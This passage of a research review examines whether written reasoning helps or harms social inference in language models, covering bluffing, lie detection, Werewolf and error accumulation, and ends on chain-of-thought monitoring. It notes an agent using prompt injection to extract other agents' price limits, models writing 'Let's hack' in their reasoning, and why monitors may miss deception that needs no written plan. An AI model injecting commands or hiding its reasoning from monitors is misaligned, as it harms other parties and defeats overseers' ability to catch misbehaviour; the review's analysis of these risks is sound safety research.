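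The winning instructions also required the agent to keep its preparation secret. This was sensible because the entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages to make other agents reveal what they were willing to offer. If an agent had written down its price limits, such an attack could expose them.

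## Bluffing and detecting lies

A negotiator who reveals a price limit may lose money, and poker depends almost entirely on hidden information. Players bet on cards their opponents can't see, so a player with a weak hand can win by betting as if it were strong. The opponent has to judge whether the player is bluffing. Deliberation could help or hurt both bluffing and detecting a bluff.

### Why good bluffing is random

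Suppose two players are competing for a pot of 100 chips, with one bet left. The bettor's hand is either certain to win or worthless, each half the time, and the caller can't tell which. The bettor can bet 100 or give up the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold, which also gives up the pot, or put in another 100 to see the hand. Calling therefore risks 100 to win 200. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

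200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100.

This is zero when *b* is one third. The caller should always fold if fewer than a third of bets are bluffs, and always call if more than a third are. At exactly a third, calling and folding do equally well. A bettor who bets every strong hand reaches that share by bluffing with half the weak ones. The table shows how each strategy does against a caller who knows it and responds as well as possible.

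| Weak hands the bettor bluffs with | Bluffs as a share of bets | Caller's best response | Bettor's average winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fold | 50 |
| Half | One third | Either | 75 |
| All | One half | Call | 50 |

A player who never bluffs wins only the pot with strong hands, because opponents fold, and wins nothing with weak ones. If a bluff wins 100 when the opponent folds and loses 100 when the opponent calls, the opponent should call half of the bets. A player who assumes that nobody bluffs will always fold, so an opponent who notices can win every pot by bluffing.

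Game theorists call this kind of plan a mixed strategy, because the player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The bettor couldn't bluff with every second weak hand, since the caller might notice the pattern. But the randomness can come from anything the caller can't see. For example, the bettor could bluff whenever the lower of two hidden cards is red.

Looking for the single best action works badly in bluffing. If the opponent calls half the time, bluffing and giving up both earn nothing on average, so they are tied. A player who always breaks the tie for the same reason becomes predictable, which does a lot of harm, but only if the opponent notices.

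### Knowing the odds without following them

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave language models a business game with the same structure. A startup earns $10 million if it makes a luxury product while a larger rival makes an affordable one, $15 million if the products are reversed, and nothing if both companies make the same type. The rival wants the startup to earn nothing. If the startup randomly chooses luxury 60% of the time, it earns $6 million on average, whatever the rival does.

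In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the startup to try for the $15 million and would block it by making an affordable product, so it chose luxury. This is level-k reasoning, as in the number-guessing game. A rival that thinks one step further will also choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing.

Models also fail after calculating the right odds. In a task about sorting genetic data, all five models that Yang and Zhang tested calculated that they should choose one gene 40% of the time and the other 60%. They then chose the 60% gene almost every time. When the researchers directly asked for a "1" 49% of the time, nearly every response was "0".

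These tests don't compare reasoning with direct answers, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) does. With thinking turned off, the models still couldn't choose numbers evenly, and Qwen3 got worse. It always gave 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Written reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the problem, at least in simple random choices.

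The bias could still make the models easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard. Against these models, the attacker would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

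Training seems to matter more than written reasoning. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek with seven hiding places against a program that could see how likely the model was to make each move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

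| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Trained further on examples (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Full Tulu training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own further training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games. The further-trained versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, much as people grow more confident when they do well. West and Potts took the moves directly from the models' output probabilities, with no written reasoning, so they isolated the effect of training.

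Written reasoning can also provide the missing randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that a model could defend itself against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, which could see every earlier move, by first writing a random string and then working out its choice from that string. Gu and colleagues found that leading models could use a random number they were given to make choices with the right odds. Reasoning is therefore useful for working out how often to bluff, as long as a random source determines when to do it.

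A model also has to recognise that it should randomise. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), two models raced seven horses of different speeds, using each horse once. Choosing at random is an optimal strategy in this game. Every round, a program offered each model a randomly chosen horse. The weaker models mostly ignored the offers, while the stronger ones tended to accept them when told that random choice was optimal.

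When the instructions instead encouraged clever play, o4-mini first guessed that choosing at random was right, but later suspected that the best strategy was more complicated. Extra thought seems to have undermined a good answer here, but this is only one example, and the instructions made the mistake more likely.

### Liar's poker

In liar's poker, each player holds some hidden digits, and the players bid on how many of a given digit everyone holds in total. Someone who bids "four 2s" claims there are at least four. The next player must either bid higher or challenge. If everyone challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or raise it once, and wins if the final bid is true. A player can bluff by bidding on a digit they don't hold.

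In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly by having it play against itself. They tested it in a small version of the game, where two players each hold three digits from 1 to 3.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% |
| A program trained to exploit Solly | 1,000 | 44% |

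Both language models bid deterministically, based on the probabilities of the digits they couldn't see, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Yet o3, the reasoning model, did better than GPT-4.1, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The difference came mostly from bidding, with o3 winning about 240 hands on its own bids and GPT-4.1 about 136. o3 calculated expected values, while GPT-4.1 was vague about probabilities. This careful arithmetic apparently more than made up for o3's assumption that nobody was bluffing.

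This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o3 and GPT-4.1 are different models. It probably also understates how much predictable play hurts the models, because Solly follows a fixed strategy and can't adjust when bids reveal an opponent's hand. Dewey and colleagues expect that people who adapt would easily beat these models in games with more players.

A small three-player test supports this. When two copies of o3 played against Solly, one gained 15 units per 100 rounds and the other lost 12. Each copy's bids closely matched its digits, so the two were colluding by accident. The copy that gained was in a better position to use the information in the bids, and the other lost as a result.

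A revised version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All of them lost to Solly without help, although models that reasoned more tended to do better. Most improved when they could see the probability Solly would give each move, and some then beat Solly. GPT-5.4 also reasoned less with this help, using 932 tokens per decision instead of 4,049. The better results probably came from Solly's advice, and the model may have reasoned less simply because it had less to work out.

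### Poker players' reasons and notes

Language models whose written reasoning is better don't always win more chips at poker. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had each model play 100 games against each of four conventional poker programs. The table shows each model's average result in chips against those programs, and how well its reasoning avoided crude rules of thumb in Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker.

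| Model | Leduc Hold'em | Limit Texas Hold'em | Reasoning score in Leduc, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +14.0 | −46.7 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | +9.0 | −71.2 | Not scored |
| o4-mini | −2.6 | −42.2 | 1.80 |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, scored much better on reasoning but won fewer chips in Leduc. In the larger game it did slightly better than the other two models. Luck could easily explain differences of this size, and the comparison is again between different models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reasoning, including its own, from only 20 examples per model.

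GPT-4o mistakenly called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. A small Qwen model correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised. Raising with a weak hand can be a good bluff, but the model had given no reason to bluff. An observer who saw only the raise couldn't tell whether it was a bluff or an error.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) therefore used an AI judge to read the reasoning behind such bets and decide whether each bluff was intentional, much as safety overseers hope to read a model's intentions. Grok 4 had the best bluffing score, which also counted whether the bluffs worked. But Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips, despite ranking fifth of seven on average across nine skills. The study compares models from different companies, so it can't show whether reasoning made any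 of them bluff better.

Bluffing also depends on knowing the opponent. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 100 hands of poker together, with or without notes they could keep between hands. Agents in every condition bluffed, but only those with notes aimed bluffs at a particular opponent's habits. These targeted bluffs occurred in 18.2% of hands when the agents also had strategy advice and in 11.6% when they didn't. One agent noted that an opponent folded under pressure, then bluffed that opponent successfully through three rounds of betting.

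However, only 55% of the agents' 56 labels for their opponents pointed in the right direction, a rate that chance could produce. The researchers also identified opponent models largely from the agents' notes, so agents without notes had less opportunity to show that they had formed any. Singla and colleagues found that memories from earlier sessions seemed to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both studies varied memory and left reasoning on, so they don't isolate the effect of deliberation either.

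### Can people sense a lie?

The player facing a bet has the opposite task of detecting deception. People are generally bad at this. They tend to believe what others tell them, and police officers do no better than anyone else, according to research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). Truth-default theory explains this as a habit of believing people unless something, such as an inconsistency or a warning, prompts suspicion.

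Some psychologists have argued that people would detect lies better by relying on intuition. Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa (2009), in *Can intuition improve deception detection performance?*, found that people judged honesty more accurately from thin slices of behaviour than from longer recordings. In a second experiment, people who did another task at the same time were more accurate than people who had to explain each decision. This resembles Ambady's result with teachers and has the same limitation.

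Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some evidence for unconscious lie detection*, measured how quickly people sorted words about lying and honesty after seeing suspects who had lied or told the truth. These indirect measures distinguished liars from truth-tellers better than people's stated judgments did, which suggested that people detect lies without realising it.

In *No evidence for unconscious lie detection*, Franz and von Luxburg (2015) reanalysed the data and argued that a significant average difference doesn't mean that anyone can tell which individuals are lying. Suppose that reactions to liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. A large enough experiment will detect that difference, but even the best cut-off would classify only 54% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

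In *Can the unconscious boost lie-detection accuracy?*, Street and Vadillo (2016) added that claims about unconscious thought often fail to replicate, and that the lie-detection experiments hadn't ruled out conscious thought. Dijksterhuis's claim that distraction improves choices met much the same objections. The case for intuitive lie detection is therefore weak.

Accuracy in detecting lies rises to around 70% when people use evidence-based methods, such as judging how detailed a statement is or questioning a suspect strategically. These methods require deliberation, so deliberation can't be harmful in general. People who think hard about a suspect's manner probably do badly because manner reveals so little about whether someone is lying.

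### Fake hotel reviews

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked language models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews were lying. Half of the reviews were fake. The table compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same companies when they were asked, in neutral terms, whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

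| Without → with reasoning (%) | Correct | Judged truthful | Fake reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 54.5 → 67.0 | 94.5 → 57.5 | about 10 → 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 → 69.5 | 79.5 → 66.5 | 33 → about 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 → 52.5 | 60.0 → 92.5 | about 44 → about 10 |

Across three versions of the question, the reasoning models judged 59.3% of reviews truthful on average, and the non-reasoning models 71.0%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps interrupt a tendency to believe, much as reflection might in people. But R1 was an exception and judged nearly all reviews truthful. The averages come from only three pairs of different models, so they are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more sceptical.

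Believing too readily also causes fewer errors when most people are honest. If 90% of the reviews were genuine and the models judged genuine and fake reviews as accurately as before, R1 would be right about 86% of the time and o3 about 73%. R1 would still miss nine out of ten fakes, which matters a lot when the goal is to find them.

Results may differ for other kinds of lie. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that GPT-4o's and Llama 3's accuracy, and how often they classified statements as true, depended heavily on the dataset. Giving the models truth-default theory as guidance generally made them classify more statements as true, whether or not the statements were true.

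Unlike a hotel review, a liar can also argue back. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models drifted towards agreement under pressure as much as non-reasoning models did. That study is about deference to users, not lie detection, but a persistent liar could easily persuade a model that gives way when challenged.

### Werewolf

In the game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who choose a victim each night. During the day, all the players debate and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

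In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games, each with two werewolves among eight players. After every public statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers won 10.

The paper gives the models' overall accuracy at spotting deception as 52%, although its detailed counts give 57%. Both figures are lower than the models would have scored by calling every statement a lie, since speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements deceptive.

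But those labels are a questionable basis for scoring. Villagers labeled 71% of their own statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%, apparently because they counted cautious wording and omissions as deceptive. A player who trusted an honest but cautious villager could therefore lose a point. The agents also reasoned privately before every judgment, so the results include no intuitive judgments for comparison.

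*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) showed more clearly what the models were missing by adding a Jester, who wins by getting expelled and so tries to look suspicious. Expelling the most suspicious player can therefore let the Jester win. With GPT-4.1 in every role, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester, but only about a third of the games with one.

The werewolves' mistake was worse. They know who their fellow werewolf is, so they know that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent villager. They should avoid voting for such a player, because they lose if the Jester is expelled. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of the main games. The models could tell who looked suspicious, but didn't work out who might want to look suspicious. Mittal varied the players' incentives but not their reasoning, so the failure can't be attributed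 to too much reasoning.

### Confident about a hidden piece

Being wrong about a hidden fact is more dangerous when the model is confident. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a chess variant in which the king's status can move secretly to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the piece that holds it. On every turn, the model had to choose a move and estimate how likely each of its opponent's pieces was to hold the king's status.

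Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more likely than not to be royal, and one of them was. Captures are a biased sample, since a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be royal. But a well-calibrated model would account for that, and at least half of these guesses would be right.

Joshi ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same weights under two output limits, which is the most useful comparison for the effect of deliberation. With the smaller limit, 7 of its 24 confident captures were right, and with a limit four times larger, 4 of 10 were. The difference could easily be chance, and a larger limit allows more reasoning but doesn't ensure it.

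Joshi also turned off reasoning in DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model then made only legal moves and played about 25 times faster, but it gave a usable estimate of the hidden piece on only 3.8% of turns. Joshi takes this low rate as a sign that the model wasn't keeping track of the board. The model may also have struggled with the required format, and we can't tell from an unusable estimate what a usable one would have been.

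More reasoning might not have identified the royal piece. Once royal status could move between pieces, even a program Joshi built to track it, with full access to the game's internal state, couldn't reliably do better than assigning equal probability to every remaining piece. The better answer was often to admit uncertainty, and a model could reach that answer by reasoning about how little it could infer from the visible moves.

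## Explanations for the harm

Deliberation could make social inference worse for several reasons. Putting reasoning into words may leave out information that the judgment needs. Later reasoning may replace a correct early answer, or small errors may add up because nobody can check the steps. Training on problems with checkable answers may make models too literal and lead them to expect too much rationality from people. Reasoning may produce a single answer where the task needs a probability distribution. Some of the apparent harm may be an artefact of how researchers ran or scored the test. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it helps to ask which losses each one can account for.

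### How much harm there is to explain

If a loss is an artefact of the test, it should disappear when researchers compare the same model with reasoning on and off, leave ample room for the answer, count unfinished responses separately and try more than one answer format. Some of the most striking losses would probably shrink a lot. The gap in emotional support disappeared when Huang and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and a 2,048-token limit may explain much of DeepSeek-R1's collapse on fourth-order beliefs.

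The evidence for other losses is stronger. Kou and colleagues gave models four times as much room, and thinking still made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. Liu and colleagues compared each model with and without thinking on the artificial-grammar and face-matching tasks, and several losses were far too large to be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues point out that a list of options often helps models in mathematics, because it narrows the possibilities and gives them something to check their results against. On HiToM, however, the list of containers seems to have drawn reasoning models away from the story. The resulting drop in performance matters to anyone who gives a model multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at following beliefs.

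### What words leave out

If putting evidence into words loses information, deliberation should do the most harm when the evidence is a face, a voice or a picture, and the least when it is already text. The results partly fit this prediction. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested got worse at matching faces when they reasoned in writing first. Zhang found that neutral filler text did almost no harm to answers about pictures, so the damage came from the content of what the models had written. Thinking helped the two larger Qwen3.5 models infer emotions from the text of Reddit arguments.

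GPT-4o's performance fell more on faces that a description could distinguish, which is harder to explain this way. Summaries of text can also lose information, even though a model could reread the story.

Researchers could largely settle whether missing details cause the harm by replacing the model's description with one that a careful person wrote, and changing nothing else. If accuracy recovered, the missing details were the cause, but if it stayed low, they couldn't be the main one.

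### Replacing a correct answer

Gong and colleagues attribute the losses on belief questions to a lack of checkable steps. They argue that a model doing mathematics can verify intermediate results, so evidence builds up as it works. When a model reasons about minds, they say, extra steps tend to amplify noise and make it lose track of whose perspective it is following, and it often abandons a correct first intuition.

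They forced answers at several lengths but reported only overall accuracy at each one, which doesn't show how often right answers became wrong. Qwen3-8B's gain from a cap on HiToM is also ambiguous, because the uncapped responses may have reached the output limit before finishing.

Kou and colleagues tracked each answer as the reasoning progressed. This method gives clearer evidence, but only if researchers count changes in both directions. Suppose a model first gets 70 of 100 questions right, and reasoning then makes 10 of those answers wrong and corrects 15 others. A researcher who counted only the newly wrong answers would find 10, even though reasoning had raised the score to 75.

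On questions about the word "some", Qwen3-8B often reached a pragmatic answer early in its reasoning and later abandoned it, but restoring those early answers recovered only part of the loss. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites research in which models' reflection mostly confirmed their answers and rarely changed them. If that holds for questions about minds, late reversals can explain only some of the losses. A model can also go wrong before it settles on any answer, and stopping it early wouldn't prevent that.

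### How small errors add up

Suppose that every step of a model's reasoning has to be right, that each step is right with probability 0.97, and that the model never catches a mistake. It reaches the correct answer after *n* steps with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for ten steps and 30% for forty. If its direct answers are right 70% of the time, reasoning for about twelve steps or more makes it less accurate.

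Catching errors changes this a great deal. Let *c* be the share of wrong steps that the model repairs, and *f* the share of correct steps that it mistakenly changes. Each step then ends up right with probability

0.97(1 − *f*) + 0.03*c*.

| What checking does | Right after 10 steps | Right after 40 steps | Steps at which a 70% direct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 30% | 12 |
| Repairs half of the errors | 86% | 55% | 24 |
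| Repairs nine in ten errors | 97% | 89% | 119 |
| Repairs half, but spoils 2% of correct steps | 70% | 25% | 11 |

In the last row, checking does more harm than good even though the model repairs half of its errors. There are about 32 correct steps for every wrong one, so checking lowers accuracy if the model spoils more than about 1.5% of its correct steps. When a model adds numbers, it can recompute the sum and be almost certain of it. But it has little to check against when it guesses why Xiao Hong smiled, and may change a correct step about as readily as a wrong one.

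The formula also makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. A model that misreads who left the room may repeat the mistake in every later step that depends on it, and some stories are easier to misread than others. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step on half of the questions and 5% on the other half. The average is still 3%, but forty uncorrected steps succeed 40% of the time instead of 30%, because the model gets two-thirds of the easier questions right. Clustered errors therefore make long reasoning less risky than the formula implies, though an error rate that rises with length would make it riskier. Some wrong steps also don't ruin the answer. The 70% wouldn't stay fixed in practice, since questions that need forty steps are usually harder to answer directly too.

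Error accumulation explains the social results less well than Gong and colleagues suggest. The largest losses occurred on HiToM, where each reasoning step can be checked against the story. If unchecked errors were the main problem, the largest losses should occur where steps are hardest to check. ToMBench has more open-ended questions about motives and feelings, and the reasoning model did better there in all five pairs. Researchers could test the explanation directly by planting one error in a model's reasoning about a belief story and another in its reasoning about someone's motives, and comparing how often it catches each.

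### Is there a best length?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, add the benefits of reasoning to this kind of calculation. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but leaves more places to go wrong. In their simplest version, a model solves a sum with *T* additions in *N* steps. It has a chance *s* of setting up each step wrongly, and a capability *M* that is higher for stronger models. Its accuracy is proportional to

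*A*(*N*) = [(1 − *s*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ.

With 20 additions, a capability of 25 and a 2% chance of a wrong set-up at each step, the predicted accuracy is 20% with one step, 38% with five and 30% with twenty. Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in small models they trained to add in steps of different sizes. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps and 68% with 24 steps.

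The best number of reasoning steps rose with the difficulty of the problem and fell as models got stronger. On competition mathematics, it was 14 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 for one with 72 billion. These figures come from only 30 questions per model, and picking the best number after seeing the scores overstates how good that number is. The formula also treats checking and backtracking, which matter most in the table above, as ordinary steps.

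Other theories similarly predict a best length for reasoning. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains it as a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts a best length that falls as models improve, although the hardest condition in its experiments showed no clear peak. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found peaks in ten tasks that require explicit logic or keeping track of a changing state.

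Long reasoning may be a result of a model's mistakes rather than their cause. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several finished answers by the same model to the same question, so neither harder questions nor a token limit can explain the differences it found. On the mathematics tests, the answer with the shortest reasoning beat a randomly chosen one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. Across all the tests, the answer with the longest reasoning did 5.4 to 18.8 points worse than a randomly chosen one. But a model may write more because it has already made a mistake, in which case cutting its reasoning short wouldn't correct the answer.

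Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that steps become less reliable as reasoning goes on because the model's attention spreads over more text. On puzzles about reordering a row of items, GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. Their fitted error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. They also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent.

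The evidence for the attention explanation is mostly correlational. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They included no condition in which models answered directly, so their results show that long problems are hard but not that reasoning made them harder. The theory also covers only tasks that require exact tracking. HiToM is the nearest social equivalent, but the pepper story has just three moves, and one method in *Mind the Perspective* answered nearly every fourth-order question correctly in explicit steps. A fixed limit of attention is therefore probably not why models fail on such stories.

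### When more thinking distracts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to reveal when longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3 improved with more reasoning. Models tended to try to use everything in the prompt. In a clear case of overwriting, some models' reasoning included the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

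Models made a related mistake when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. For instance, they recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply the usual solution, although the question was only how many rooms there were. Claude's error about Adu's flower looks much the same.

The closest task to social inference was predicting students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time predicted grades best, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely fixed this. The task is about people, but it doesn't involve working out what anyone believes or wants.

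Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic tests, and its effect on the grades task varied by model. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop, from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions, appeared only when Gema and colleagues ranked its answers by their natural length, so here again the long reasoning may be a symptom of the model's difficulty rather than its cause. They also asked models about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3 rose from 72% to 76%. Most results on similar questions were flat or noisy, and these questions concern a model's stated preferences, not its understanding of others.

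### When nobody can know the answer

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) argues that anyone who can't tell how reliable their evidence is should stop after the few best clues. To test this on models, Bogdan wrote questions that nobody can yet answer, such as which two powers will sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. The correct option was "cannot be determined". Seven models chose it 77.1% of the time when answering directly, 66.5% after up to three reasoning steps and 64.4% after about fifteen. On control questions with definite answers, reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points.

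Accumulation doesn't explain this pattern well, because most of the loss came with the first few steps, and five times as many steps added little to it. It seems more likely that any request to reason pushes a model to commit to an answer. The scoring is also debatable, because it counted a sensible forecast as an error. The loss was clearest in the capable open models, less certain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

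Bogdan assigned the amount of reasoning at random. This mattered because the result changed sign when the analysis instead used the number of steps that models actually wrote. Studies that only correlate reasoning length with accuracy can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

Of the 31 unanswerable questions, only two were about how to act strategically towards others. A pilot gives one example of how reasoning might affect answers to such questions. Mistral 7B was asked to decide whether to join four other firms in adopting an auditing standard, without being told what they or a regulator would do. In all three direct attempts, it answered that this couldn't be determined, but it never did so in 12 attempts with reasoning. This is the closest the general research on overlong reasoning comes to social inference, and it covers only one question and one small model.

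### Habits from training

If training on checkable problems teaches bad habits, those habits should also appear in direct answers, and to some extent they do. Binz and colleagues found that models trained to reason matched people's responses slightly less well than their base models did, even when they answered without writing anything first. West and Potts found that base models were harder to exploit in games of chance than further-trained ones. Hu and colleagues' survey cites evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives, which may explain these results.

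But such training can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o weren't reasoning models, yet step-by-step prompts still made them predict that people would choose gambles by expected value. They may have learned this from ordinary text, which contains many worked examples of rational choice. Kou and colleagues also didn't find that any one kind of training consistently made models interpret "some" more literally.

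Training may also teach a model how long to reason. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved a model towards the number of reasoning steps that worked best on its training task. A length that suits mathematics could be wrong for understanding a conversation, but their experiments included no social tasks. To separate the effects of training from those of reasoning, researchers could train copies of one base model by the same method, some on mathematics and some on predicting real people's responses, then test them all with thinking on and off.

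### One answer where the task needs several

Giving a single answer does harm only when the task is to predict a distribution. This fits the results on gambles, where single answers hid how divided people were. The problem should disappear if the model can state percentages instead, and in SimBench, where models did that, step-by-step prompts made little difference. But even with percentages, the estimates for gambles still shifted towards expected value, so overestimating people's rationality is a separate problem.

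Models also settle on one action in bluffing, where they should mix several, though they are bad at choosing randomly even with thinking turned off. A test could separate faulty reasoning from faulty random choice by asking a model, after the same reasoning, for both its action and the probability it intends to give each option. If the probabilities are good but the actions don't follow them, the model needs a source of randomness rather than less reasoning.

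### Where people and models are alike

The closest match is between people who explain their ratings and models that reason about grades. Students who gave reasons for liking a jam moved away from the experts' ratings, and Claude Opus 4 moved away from the best predictor of grades. In both cases, deliberation seems to give more weight to considerations that are easy to state and sound relevant. This shared mechanism is plausible, though for the students it is inferred from their ratings. It would also explain why examples helped Claude, as feedback helps people learn which cues to trust.

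The parallel between people and models is weaker for faces and pictures. Describing a face or picture can worsen a later choice in both, but the three accounts of verbal overshadowing don't fully apply to models. The impairment in people can wear off, which suggests a temporary change in how they process what they see, whereas a model's description stays in its input and can continue to determine its answer.

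Accumulated errors probably matter little for the human results, because describing a face or explaining a rating doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps. When interpreting the word "some", people and models differ even in the outcome, since a little more time seems to make people slightly more pragmatic, while long reasoning makes many models more literal.

### Which explanations fit which tasks

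The ratings below are judgments of how well each explanation accounts for the losses on each kind of task. "Likely" means an experiment fairly directly supports the explanation as at least part of the cause, for at least some models or people. "Possible" means the explanation fits the results but no experiment has isolated it. "Unlikely" means the results or the nature of the task count against it. For bluffing, the ratings concern the failure to randomise, which also occurs without reasoning. Negotiation is omitted because the few comparisons of the same model with more and less reasoning found gains or no clear change.

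| Task | Words lose information | Later steps overwrite | Errors accumulate | Training habits | One answer, not a distribution | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recognising a face | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Not applicable | Unlikely | Likely (caution) |
| People rating others after giving reasons | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Not applicable | Unlikely | Possible |
| Models matching faces or judging pictures | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
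| Models following nested beliefs | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely (format, perhaps truncation) |
| Models inferring mental states from conversation | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Models reading "some" and "or" | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Models predicting choices between gambles | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
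| Models bluffing | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible |

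## Safety plans that rely on reading a model's reasoning

If written reasoning adds little to some judgments about people, a model may be able to make those judgments without writing anything down. This matters for AI safety because some developers look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The method's success depends on the model's monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict misbehaviour from what they can observe, here the written reasoning.

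### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, sets out the plan. An automated monitor reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. Models that misbehaved in tests have often written things as plain as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. Developers usually reward only the final answer when they train a model to reason, so training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent.

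Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans might show up in its text. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't have to.

In nearly all leading models, one pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require this kind of planning.

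Monitoring is less secure when a model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to. Further training could weaken that tendency, and a model that knows someone is reading might override it. Korbak and colleagues say that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a monitor can still catch some misbehaviour, but finding none isn't strong evidence of safety.

### Why social inference might be a weak spot

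The distinction leads to an argument that this plan works less well for manipulation and deception than for other dangers:

1. Reading a model's reasoning gives the most assurance about tasks that the model can't do without it.
2. Models do some social inference about as well with little or no written reasoning.
3. Manipulation and deception draw on social inference.
4. So innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a model isn't manipulating or deceiving anyone.
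5. If reasoning also makes models less accurate about people, developers have a motive to shorten it, which leaves less to read.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot in strength.

### When a model has to write

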